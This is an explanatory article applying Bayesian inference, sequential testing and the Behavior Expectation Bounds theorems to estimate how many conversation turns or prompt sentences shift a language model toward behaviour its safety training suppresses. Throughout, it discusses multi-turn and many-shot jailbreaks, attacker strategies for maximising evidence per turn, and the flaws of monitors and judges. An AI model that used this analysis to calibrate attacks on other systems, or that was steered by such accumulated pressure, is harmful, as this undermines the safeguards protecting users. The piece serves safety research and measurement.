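# How many turns of dialogue it takes to shift a language model toward unwanted behaviour

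## What does it mean to say that a dialogue gives a model evidence?

Given a stretch of text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous and varied body of text, including encyclopaedia articles, novels, forum arguments and computer code. In post-training, they adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing good replies and discouraging harmful ones, until it refuses most of the requests they want it to refuse. Its behaviour can still change over a long conversation. One statistical theory is that each turn gives the model evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and its behaviour shifts once enough evidence has accumulated.

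A turn here means one user message and the model's reply to it. Within a conversation, the model receives earlier turns only as text. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) represents the reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where q_t is the new message and H_{t−1} is the list of all earlier messages and replies. So the model's own earlier replies are part of its input, just as the user's messages are.

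In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the model as continuing a script, a dialogue in which one character is "the Assistant". Post-training determines what sort of character the Assistant is likely to be. If the Assistant's reply begins compliantly, it will most likely continue that way. They are unsure how complete this account is.

Post-training lowers the probability of unwanted behaviour without necessarily removing the ability. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. They fitted a curve to each version's behaviour as examples accumulated in the prompt, which separated the starting probability of a behaviour from how readily the model picked it up from examples. Training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not change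 how readily the model picked it up. This result comes from one pair of models and does not always hold. In the group's small synthetic models, direct preference optimisation, which contrasts preferred with rejected text, also damaged what the model knew about the tasks. Unwanted behaviour also persists in recent models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report issued with the model), Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did.

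### The latent-hypothesis view

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that a prompt works as evidence. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with being the first to do so. They wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, given a line stating Einstein's nationality, another stating Gandhi's, and a third that stops after Marie Curie's name, GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

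Their explanation starts from how pretraining text comes about. Suppose the source of each document first draws a hidden "concept", such as *short biography* or *news item with its topic*, and then draws the words according to that concept. A model that has learned to predict such documents well must work out, from the words so far, which concept is in play. Its prediction is then a weighted average:

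p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts.

Each further example shifts the weights p(concept | prompt). After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one scales as exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example (defined below). If r settles at a negative number, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially and the prompt in effect selects one concept. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the information in each example exceeds the noise from the unnatural joins between examples.

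"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests this idea on GINC, a synthetic data set of about ten million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples (up to 64) and with the length of each one. Extra examples did not help when the model was pretrained on a single concept, which left nothing to infer, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining.

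That last result matters for safety because it implies that a conversation can only select behaviour the model has already learned to produce. The limit is less strict in practice. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the same theory mentions a case where GPT-3 learned an artificial mapping from sports to animals almost perfectly, and suggests that a model may combine several familiar concepts into a new one.

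The same post shows that an example can provide evidence beyond its literal content. In experiments on 12 models, Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of options, and performance barely fell. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answers with unrelated words, lowered performance by up to 16 percentage points. On the Bayesian reading, the models given random answers could still infer the task from the format, the subject matter and the range of answers.

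Applied to unwanted behaviour, the concept becomes a latent hypothesis, which is an unobserved explanation of the text so far that, if true, would change how the text goes on. Examples are "the character I am writing does this sort of thing" and "this request is harmless". A model need not hold either as a conscious thought. Saying that it "believes" a hypothesis means that its next-word probabilities look like those of a reasoner who assigns the hypothesis a high probability. Whether the probabilities do look like that has to be tested. Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian curve fits well but that curves with no Bayesian content fit about equally well, and they do not claim to have shown that models are Bayesian. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models that receive evidence over several turns, and found both real inference of hidden structure and departures from rational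 updating.

Some text also changes a model's behaviour without being evidence of anything. Marks and colleagues discuss meaningless strings, found by computer search, that make a model comply. They doubt that such a string makes a compliant Assistant more plausible, and think it exploits a fault in the model. A theory of accumulating evidence can't predict how many turns it takes to exploit such a fault.

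### Odds, log-odds and the evidence in a turn

Let U be the hypothesis that the unwanted behaviour belongs in the text, and W the hypothesis that it does not. Suppose the prior odds of U to W, before the conversation starts, are 1 to 1,000, and each turn is five times as probable under U as under W. By Bayes' rule, each turn multiplies the odds by 5, so after three turns they are 125 to 1,000, or 1 to 8.

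Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The prior log-odds are ln(1/1,000) = −6.91. Each turn contributes a log-likelihood ratio of ln 5 = 1.61, and three of them bring the total to −2.08, which is ln(1/8). Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build their model of changing personas on this sum:

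log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio.

| Turns so far | Odds of U to W | Log-odds | Probability of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 200 | −5.30 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 40 | −3.69 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | −2.08 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 to 1.6 | −0.47 | 38% |
| 5 | 3.1 to 1 | +1.14 | 76% |

Each turn raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability hardly moves for the first two turns and then rises steeply. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the fourth turn was unusually persuasive, even though it provided as much evidence as the first. U becomes the more probable hypothesis at the fifth turn.

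Real turns vary in how much evidence they give. Suppose a certain kind of remark appears in half of all turns if U is true and in a tenth of them if W is true. A turn with the remark multiplies the odds of U by 0.5/0.1 = 5. A turn without it multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, which is evidence for W. In natural logarithms, these factors are 1.61 and −0.59, so if U is true, the average contribution per turn is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × (−0.59) = 0.51. This average is the KL divergence of U from W (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation when U is true. At 0.51 a turn, making up the deficit of 6.91 takes about 14 turns. If W is true, the average evidence for W is 0.37 a turn, so the divergence depends on which hypothesis is true.

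The sum is valid only if each turn's probability takes the earlier turns into account. A message that repeats the previous one adds almost no evidence, because the repetition is to be expected under either hypothesis. Bigelow and colleagues assume in their model that the total grows more slowly than the number of examples.

### Turns, shots and fresh attempts

Three experimental set-ups expose a model to repeated pressure, and their counts are not interchangeable.

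A many-shot prompt is a single message or block of input containing dozens to thousands of example exchanges, called shots, for the model to imitate. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 shots, laid out like turns of a chat. Someone other than the model wrote both sides of every exchange, so each shot can demonstrate the same behaviour.

In a multi-turn attack, a user tries over several turns to obtain behaviour the model was trained to refuse, and the model writes its own replies. Those replies stay in the history, so a refusal at turn two counts, on the theory, as evidence for W. The number of turns can understate the user's effort. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of such attacks, allows for several queries within each turn, so a user who tries four versions of every message in a five-turn attack makes twenty queries. Zhang and colleagues therefore count turns, retries of a turn, and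 restarts from an earlier point separately.

In fresh attempts, the user sends the same request in a new conversation each time, so the history is empty and no evidence accumulates. An attempt can still succeed by luck, because the model samples its words at random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With the 0.1% from the example above, three attempts give a 0.3% chance, compared with 11% after three turns of evidence. It takes about 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

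Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed by chance when p is a little larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the older model Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. Half of the requests got at least one successful answer, according to the stricter of their judges. They describe the model's safety training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". A ten-turn conversation also gives the model ten chances to comply, so a success rate that climbs with the number of turns does not by itself show that evidence is building up.

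### Whose evidence?

"The conversation is a test" can describe three parties, each with a different question.

The model uses the dialogue to infer what text it is continuing, with U and W as the hypotheses. It must reply at every turn, so it cannot wait until the evidence is conclusive. Theorems that treat a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved sources are about this inference.

The attacker wants to know how the model responds. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much each answer reveals about a hidden property of the target. It derives a minimum number of queries, log(1/ε) divided by the information leaked per query, where ε is the error rate the attacker will accept. For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 6.6 bits, so at half a bit per query the attacker needs at least 14 queries. Like the formula for the model's log-odds, this one divides a logarithm by a rate,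 but here the information flows from the model to the attacker. An attacker can learn a lot from a series of refusals that don't change the model's own odds.

A monitor is a person or separate program that reads the conversation and judges whether the user is mounting an attack. Because it can stop the exchange once it has enough evidence, it is the closest match to the sequential probability ratio test, Abraham Wald's procedure for adding up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses a threshold. Missing an attack and stopping a harmless conversation both do harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the model's safety classifiers cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

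### What an attack success rate measures

In most experiments, researchers can't observe these log-odds directly. They instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtained the unwanted output, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once, however many tries each took, although the name suggests a share of attacks. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The first had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

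The judge then adds errors of its own. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR for single attempts is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. For a well-defended model the second term can dominate. With α at 2%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures reports 6.7%, more than three times the truth.

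Actual judges disagree by more than that. Nguyen and colleagues scored a translation-based attack at 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and at 2.7% when a language model graded whether the reply was specific and convincing. They checked the final replies by hand for one of the three target models, and in 31 of 50 the model had only translated the request back into English. Using a better model as judge does not resolve the disagreement either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran competing evaluation methods on the same judge model and still found substantial differences in how well they agreed with human labels.

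The number of turns an attack takes also depends on the judge. *SoK* defines a multi-turn attack as successful when the judge's score reaches a preset threshold within the allowed number of turns. A lenient judge can therefore record success earlier than a strict one in the same conversation, and neither result has to match the turn at which the model's own odds reach the crossing point.

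## How many observations does a sequential test need?

Statisticians have long known how many observations it takes for a running total of log-likelihood ratios to reach a threshold. Sequential analysis is the theory of tests in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to collect another. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Abraham Wald came to it through a problem that Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis met during the Second World War, while working as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the theory's central procedure, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

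### Wald's test

U again stands for the hypothesis that the unwanted behaviour belongs in the text, and W for its rival. The tester first chooses two acceptable error rates: a, the probability of deciding for U when W is true, and b, the probability of deciding for W when U is true. The test then runs as follows.

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. After each observation, add its log-likelihood ratio, ln(probability under U / probability under W).
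3. If the sum has reached ln((1 − b)/a), stop and decide for U. If it has fallen to ln(b/(1 − a)), stop and decide for W. Otherwise take another observation.

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, derives these thresholds. Suppose the test decides for U whenever the data are at least B times as probable under U as under W. The sequences that end in that decision have a total probability of 1 − b if U is true and a if W is true, so 1 − b must be at least B times a, and B can be at most (1 − b)/a. Exchanging the hypotheses in this argument gives the lower threshold. Both thresholds are approximations, because the running sum usually jumps a little past a threshold instead of landing on it.

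With error rates of 1% each, the thresholds are +4.6 and −4.6. The remark from the earlier example appears in half of all turns under U and a tenth of them under W, so a turn with the remark adds 1.61 to the running total and a turn without it subtracts 0.59. Three turns in a row with the remark are enough to decide for U, and eight in a row without it are enough to decide for W.

### How long the test runs

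Wald's identity gives the average number of observations a sequential test needs. If the observations are independent and have the same distribution, the average sum when the test stops equals the average contribution of one observation times the average number of observations. This holds even though the data determine when the test stops. Whether the test reaches turn k depends only on earlier turns, so the contribution of turn k has its usual average among the runs that reach it.

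If U is true, the average contribution is the KL divergence D(U‖W). The test ends near its upper threshold with probability 1 − b and near its lower one with probability b, so the expected number of observations is about

[(1 − b) ln((1 − b)/a) + b ln(b/(1 − a))] / D(U‖W).

When the error rates are small, the first term dominates, and the expression is close to the upper threshold divided by the KL divergence. In the example the numerator is 4.50, so the average is about 9 turns if U is true (4.50/0.51) and about 12 if W is true (4.50/0.37). The true averages are somewhat higher because the last step can go past the threshold, though by no more than the largest possible single step. Adding that step to the threshold gives upper limits of about 12 and 14 turns.

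Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a chapter of course notes, calls this result "unexpectedly strong", because one might have hoped that letting a test run longer under one hypothesis would shorten it under the other.

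The notes also include an example without overshoot, in which each observation doubles or halves the likelihood ratio. A fixed-length test needs 23 observations to keep both error rates at 5%. An SPRT that stops when the ratio reaches 32 or 1/32 has error rates of 3% and takes 14 observations on average. The guarantee applies to the average number of observations, so an unlucky run can still take more than 23.

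### Tests of fixed length

When the number of observations n is fixed in advance, the probabilities of error shrink exponentially as n grows, at a rate called the error exponent. This rate depends on which errors the tester wants to reduce.

Stein's lemma applies when a tester tolerates a fixed chance of missing U and wants to make false decisions for U as rare as possible. The probability of a false decision for U then falls roughly as exp(−n × D(U‖W)). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* gives the example of a tester who accepts a 0.1% chance of one error and wants the other below 10⁻⁴⁰. As a rule of thumb, this tester needs ln(10⁴⁰), or about 92, divided by the divergence per turn, which is about 180 turns at a divergence of 0.51. The calculation leaves out the 0.1% because changing it would not alter the exponent.

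A tester who wants both errors to shrink has to accept a slower rate. The best rate for the two together is the Chernoff information,

C = −min ln Σ U(x)^(1−λ) W(x)^λ,

where the sum runs over all possible observations x and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. It measures how little the two distributions overlap. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II* shows that the rate is the same for every prior that gives both hypotheses some probability.

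For the remark example, C is 0.112 a turn, far below either KL divergence. Dividing ln 100 by 0.112 gives an estimate of 41 turns to bring both error rates down to 1%. An exact calculation shows that 25 turns are enough if the test decides for U whenever at least seven of them contain the remark. The exponent correctly describes how fast the error rates fall in the long run, but the estimate leaves out a factor that matters a good deal in conversations of realistic length.

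Sequential tests avoid most of this trade-off. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) recounts Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that the SPRT achieves both KL divergences as error exponents at once, measured against the average number of observations. This is possible because the test stops early when the data are clear and continues when they are not. In an extreme example from MIT OpenCourseWare, half of all observations look the same under both hypotheses, and the other half identify the true hypothesis with certainty. With any fixed number of observations, there is some chance that all of them will be uninformative. A sequential test can continue until the first informative observation, which takes two observations on average, and so never makes an error.

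### When belief crosses over, and how fast doubt shrinks

The number of turns at which U becomes the more probable hypothesis is the prior deficit divided by the evidence per turn. An error exponent instead describes how fast the remaining chance of error falls as observations accumulate. The two calculations are easy to confuse because both divide a logarithm by a rate.

Suppose U starts with a probability of one in a million. The deficit is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, where a nat is the unit of evidence in natural logarithms. At a steady 0.5 nats a turn, the model reaches even odds after about 28 turns. Reaching 99% takes another ln 99 = 4.6 nats, for a total of about 37 turns. At 2 nats a turn, it reaches even odds after about 7 turns and 99% after a little over 9.

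| Prior probability of U | Nats per turn | Turns to even odds | Turns to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| 1 in a million | 2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 41.4 | 50.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

The prior affects only how many turns it takes to reach even odds. Going from even odds to 99% takes 9.2 turns at 0.5 nats per turn and 2.3 turns at 2 nats per turn. Predicting when the unwanted behaviour will become more likely than not therefore requires the prior as well as the exponent.

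The table also shows how much safety training can help if it lowers the prior but leaves the evidence per turn unchanged, as Arora and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. Each thousandfold reduction in the probability of U adds 6.9 nats to the deficit, which takes nearly 14 extra turns to overcome when the evidence is weak but only three or four when it is strong.

Doubt shrinks at different rates depending on how it is measured. In the remark example, the odds in favour of W fall by a factor of exp(−0.51) per turn in a typical conversation from U (the KL rate). The probability that a balanced fixed-length test gives the wrong answer falls more slowly, by a factor of about exp(−0.112) per turn (the Chernoff rate), because its errors come from conversations in which the remark turns up unusually often or unusually rarely. The KL rate applies when forecasting what a model will usually do after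 n turns, and the Chernoff rate when estimating how often a judge of n-turn conversations will be wrong.

### One threshold and no choice of when to stop

Unlike Wald's tester, a language model cannot delay its reply until it has more data, and it never has to decide in favour of W. Only the upper threshold matters for its behaviour, so this is a first-passage problem, which means finding when a fluctuating sum first reaches a given level.

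If the turns are independent draws from U, the expected time to reach a single upper threshold is at most the sum of the threshold and the largest possible step, divided by the KL divergence, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows in its proof about the SPRT. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and the remark example, the average crossing time is between 13.5 and 16.7 turns. Individual conversations vary a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly eight turns. One in 32 has the remark in each of its first five turns and crosses at the fifth. Because of this variation, a single figure for the number of turns it takes would be misleading even if the theory were exactly right.

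If the text comes from W, the sum tends to fall and most conversations never cross the threshold. Wald's likelihood ratio identity, given in Coad's notes, implies that the probability of the likelihood ratio ever reaching B is at most 1/B, however long the conversation lasts. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, this upper limit is 0.1%. The identity does not require the turns to be independent.

In a long conversation without an attacker, an ideal Bayesian reader of text that W describes correctly would almost never cross over because of length alone. If a model does drift in ordinary use, it seems that, within the theory, either the text differs from what W predicts or the model is not updating as Bayes' rule requires. A model's behaviour might also change with length for reasons unrelated to evidence.

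Crossing even odds is also less decisive than a verdict. The sum can fall back, and the model can produce the unwanted behaviour before the crossing because it samples its replies. In the earlier example, each turn multiplied the odds by five, and U became the more probable hypothesis at the fifth turn. If the probability of U after each of the first four turns were also the chance of an unwanted reply, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such reply in those four turns. This calculation ignores the evidence in the model's own replies, which can count against U.

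### Text that someone has chosen

The KL divergence applies to text drawn at random from U, but an attacker chooses which messages to send. In the remark example, an attacker who includes the remark in every message contributes 1.61 nats a turn instead of 0.51. This moves the crossing from around turn 14 to turn 5 if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and from around turn 27 to turn 9 if they are one in a million.

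So the floor on the number of turns is

n ≥ prior deficit / largest attainable log-likelihood ratio per turn.

An estimate based on the KL divergence can be several times too high, which makes a model look safer than it is.

For text from any source Q, the average contribution per observation is D(Q‖W) − D(Q‖U). A proof from MIT OpenCourseWare uses this identity. The attacker's constant remark has a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 from W and ln 2 = 0.69 from U, and the difference is the 1.61 above. When Q is U, the second term is zero, leaving the KL divergence D(U‖W). Text that is merely strange need not help an attacker, because the two terms cancel if a message is equally improbable under both hypotheses.

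The theory does not determine how large the best attainable ratio is. The proof that bounds the crossing time assumes some limit on the evidence in a single observation. Without that limit, a single message that is almost impossible under W could be enough to cross the threshold. The minimum number of observations therefore has to be measured on a particular model, and a measurement made with one attacker's messages only shows what that attacker found.

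An attacker wants to give the model as much evidence for U as possible, so the relevant quantity for the model is the largest likelihood ratio. The literature on adversarial testing mostly studies an adversary with the opposite aim. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* concerns an adversary who picks the distribution of each sample from a permitted set to make the tester's job as hard as possible. For fixed-length tests, an earlier result that it cites puts the exponent at the smallest KL divergence between any permitted pair of distributions. That divergence is the relevant quantity for a monitor trying to recognise an attack, because the same attacker wants to give the monitor as little evidence as possible.

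Wald's sequential probability ratio test fits the attacker's search better than the model's behaviour, since an attacker can choose when to stop. *Bits Leaked per Query*, by Kaneko and Baldwin, uses this test to argue that an attacker who wants to learn a yes-or-no property of a model can come close to the paper's minimum number of queries, log(1/ε)/I, where I is the information leaked per query. In experiments on seven models, the number of queries used by attacks that adapted to the replies was almost exactly inversely proportional to I. On logarithmic axes, the slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the −1 that the theory predicts. For attacks that worked through paraphrases without adapting, the slopes were between −0.32 and +0.26.

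The formula can't be a strict minimum in general, though. If a single reply reveals the property outright, it leaks one bit and one query is enough, but for an error rate of 1% the formula gives nearly seven. It is safer to read the formula as a scaling law for replies that each reveal little.

### Turns that depend on one another

Wald's identity and the exponents above assume that observations are independent and identically distributed. The turns of a conversation meet neither condition, because each turn depends on the ones before it.

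The 1/B limit on false crossings still holds when observations depend on one another, and Stein's exponent has a counterpart for dependent sequences whose long-run averages settle down. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this counterpart is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole sequence, divided by its length. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences of its turns, each calculated given the turns before it. If each turn contributes less than the last, as may happen when similar examples accumulate, dividing the deficit by the evidence in the first turn underestimates the number of turns needed.

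Chernoff information has no such chain rule. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) show this with a small example in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a paper about an audit called IRIS. The audit checks whether a provider is running the model it advertises by asking for random numbers or strings and comparing the results with the genuine model's. In the example, a response has two symbols. Under one hypothesis, it is 00 or 11 with equal probability. Under the other, each symbol is independently 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The first symbol alone poses the same problem as the remark in a single turn, since the probability of a 1 is 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second.

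| Nats | First symbol | Second symbol, given the first | Sum of the parts | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.511 | 1.204 | 1.715 | 1.715 |
| Chernoff information | 0.112 | 1.204 | 1.316 | 0.347 |

The KL parts add up exactly to the total, but the Chernoff parts add up to nearly four times the total, partly because each part can use its own best λ while the whole response has to use a single one. Doubling the figure for one symbol gives 0.225, which is too low because it leaves out the evidence provided by the two symbols always matching.

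Chernoff information adds up across independent queries, so m queries provide m times as much information as one. The audit's measurements are consistent with this. On six Qwen3 models, accuracy at naming the model rose from 62% with one query to 95% with 48. On commercial models, asking for longer responses had no stable effect on accuracy.

A conversation is more like one long response than a set of separate queries, so multiplying a single-turn Chernoff figure by the number of turns can give a result that is too high or too low. The multiplication would be valid for fresh conversations, but the model starts each of those from its prior.

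The audit is also relevant to hypotheses that predict unwanted behaviour only now and then, such as "this character occasionally does this". Zhang and colleagues consider a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute model. In one of their tests on commercial models, detection took about 8 queries when the substitute answered 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Halving the fraction doubled the number of queries because the substitute produced some outputs that the genuine model almost never does. Where the two models' outputs overlap heavily, halving the fraction quadruples the number of queries. By the same reasoning, a model reading the dialogue would be slow to detect a character who misbehaves in one turn out of twenty, unless W almost rules out that misbehaviour.

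## What has been proved about the length of a misaligning prompt or conversation?

A prior and a rate of evidence give a number of turns only if the model updates on text by Bayes' rule. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023; revised for the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) assumes that it does, and proves how much text is then enough to bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, has four main theorems, which cover a single prompt, a prompt that follows the developer's own instructions, a conversation, and a system that picks the best of several replies. All four measure length in sentences, and none directly predicts a number of turns.

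### The two-component mixture

The framework gives every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. The model is misalignable to a negative level γ if, for any margin ε, some prompt brings that average below γ + ε.

Wolf and colleagues then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture,

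P = α·U + (1 − α)·W.

U is an ill-behaved component, whose average score is at most γ after every possible prompt, and W is everything else. The weight α is the probability of U before any text arrives, so ln(1/α) is in effect the prior deficit. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule changes the weight of U to

1 / (1 + (1 − α)/α × W(s)/U(s)),

which is the earlier log-odds sum in another form.

Three more numbers describe how fast text moves the weight:

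- **β** is a lower limit on the evidence in ill-behaved text. Each further sentence from U favours U over W by more than β nats on average, however many sentences came before.
- **β′** is an upper limit on the evidence in well-behaved text. Each further sentence from W favours W by less than β′ nats on average.
- **σ²** limits the variation. Over n sentences, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance below nσ².

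### One prompt

Theorem 1 states that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the average score below γ + ε. The proof has three steps.

1. Draw n sentences from U. Their total log-likelihood ratio is more than βn on average, so at least one such text exceeds βn. For that text, W(s)/U(s) is below exp(−βn).
2. After this text, the weight left to W is at most (1 − α)/α × W(s)/U(s). Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the model's average score differs from U's by at most twice that weight.
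3. Make n large enough that W(s)/U(s) is below αε/4. The difference is then smaller than ε, and U's own average is at most γ.

Suppose U starts at one in a million, each ill-behaved sentence carries 2 nats, and ε is 0.1. The sum is 13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 17.5 nats, so nine sentences are enough, compared with seven to reach even odds.

The proof shows only that a suitable prompt exists, but an appendix extends the result to prompts drawn at random from U. Such a prompt works with probability 1 − δ if it is longer than both 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences and twice the length in Theorem 1. Under the theory's assumptions, misaligning prompts are therefore common among texts that an ill-behaved source would write.

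### Instructions in advance, and a choice of replies

Developers often place their own text before the user's, telling the model how to behave. In the theory, this aligning prompt is evidence for W. Theorem 2 shows that it delays misalignment without preventing it. If the aligning prompt has m sentences typical of W, the user's text needs at most

(β′/β)·m + (σ/β)·√(m/δ) + 1

more sentences than in Theorem 1, with probability 1 − δ. The first term cancels the average evidence in the aligning prompt, and the second allows for one that happens to be unusually strong. The extra sentence is an openly ill-behaved one, because after neutral or polite text the two components may predict much the same continuation. (The published statement of the theorem has ln(1/δ) where its proof needs ln(1/ε).)

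Theorem 4 concerns a provider that samples n replies and shows the user the one with the best score. The user sees an unwanted reply only if all n come from U, and overcoming this takes another ln(n)/β sentences. For 100 replies, that is 4.6 nats of extra evidence. The best of 100 has an even chance of being unwanted when the log-odds of U reach about 5.0, compared with zero for a single reply. This delays the shift by about ten turns if each turn adds half a nat, but by only a quarter of a sentence if each sentence adds 20 nats. The calculation assumes that the scoring never makes a mistake.

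### Replies as counter-evidence

While U is improbable, the model's replies in a conversation almost always come from W, and each one is evidence for W. Theorem 3 therefore requires more text from the user than a single prompt does. With n replies in the history, the total that suffices is

Σ|qᵢ| = (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + Σ[(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n,

where |qᵢ| and |aᵢ| are the lengths of the user's i-th message and the model's i-th reply. The first part is Theorem 1. The rest repeats the cost of an aligning prompt for every reply, as if the model wrote itself a new set of instructions at each turn. The proof builds the conversation message by message: each message cancels the reply before it and makes up 1/n of the original deficit.

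This formula takes the number of turns as an input and gives an amount of text, which grows with the number of turns. Within this theory, an attacker with no limit on message length has no reason to use more than one turn. If multi-turn attacks do better than single prompts in practice, the advantage must come from something the theorem leaves out. For example, an attacker can adapt to the model's replies and start with requests the model is willing to fulfil.

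The number of turns can be calculated by assuming that each one contributes a fixed amount of evidence. If the deficit is 13.8 nats, each user message reduces it by 1.0 and each well-behaved reply adds back 0.6, then the deficit shrinks by 0.4 nats a turn and closing it takes about 35 turns (13.8/0.4). Without the replies, 14 turns would be enough.

| User's message | Model's reply | Net gain per turn | Turns to even odds |
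|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 14 |
| +1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 20 |
| +1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 35 |
| +1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 139 |
| +1.0 | −1.0 or less | none | never |

When the reply nearly cancels the message, a small error in either figure greatly changes the estimated number of turns. Changing the reply's effect from −0.6 to −0.9 quadruples the number, and at −1.0 the conversation never crosses the threshold. This calculation assumes that every turn has the same effect. Real turns vary, so first-passage times vary here too.

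An ill-behaved reply adds to the user's evidence instead of cancelling it, because Wolf and colleagues assume that any ill-behaved sentence is more probable under U than under W. Suppose the character in U complies with 46% of requests and the one in W with 1%. A refusal then subtracts ln(0.99/0.54), or 0.6 nats, as in the example, while a compliant reply adds ln(0.46/0.01), or 3.8 nats. Replacing one refusal with one compliant reply therefore shifts the total by 4.4 nats, and the crossing comes about 11 turns earlier. Theorem 3 leaves out this effect because it assumes that every reply is well-behaved, which is the worst case for the attacker.

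If an ideal Bayesian model samples replies from its own probabilities, the expected probability of U after a reply equals the probability before it. Many small falls after refusals balance a few large rises after compliant replies. Averaged over possible conversations, any lasting movement towards U therefore has to come from the user's text. The probability of U can still rise quickly in a single conversation after one unlikely reply.

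### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract U and W from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built stand-ins from Llama 2 13B chat, released in 2023. For U, they fine-tuned a copy on statements that express the negative side of a behaviour, and for W they used the unmodified chat model. They tested two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Both are attitudes a model might express, unlike the dangerous requests used in most attack studies.

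For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20 nats, β′ at about 30 and σ² at about 50. A β of 20 nats means a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 million to one from a single sentence. Their estimate of β for opposition to immigration was about half as large. They estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 across their experiments. With these figures for agreeableness and ε and δ both set to 0.1, the theorems give the following lengths.

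| Setting | Sentences of user text that suffice |
|---|---|
| One prompt (Theorem 1) | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| After a ten-sentence aligning prompt (Theorem 2) | about 21 |
| Conversation with five one-sentence replies (Theorem 3) | 26 to 27 |
| One prompt, best of 100 replies (Theorem 4) | 1.3 to 1.9 |

Some of the gap between the figures for a single prompt and a conversation comes from the method of proof, which allows for an unusually strong reply at every turn separately. Because strong and weak replies partly cancel, limiting their sum instead would reduce the conversation figure to about 16 sentences.

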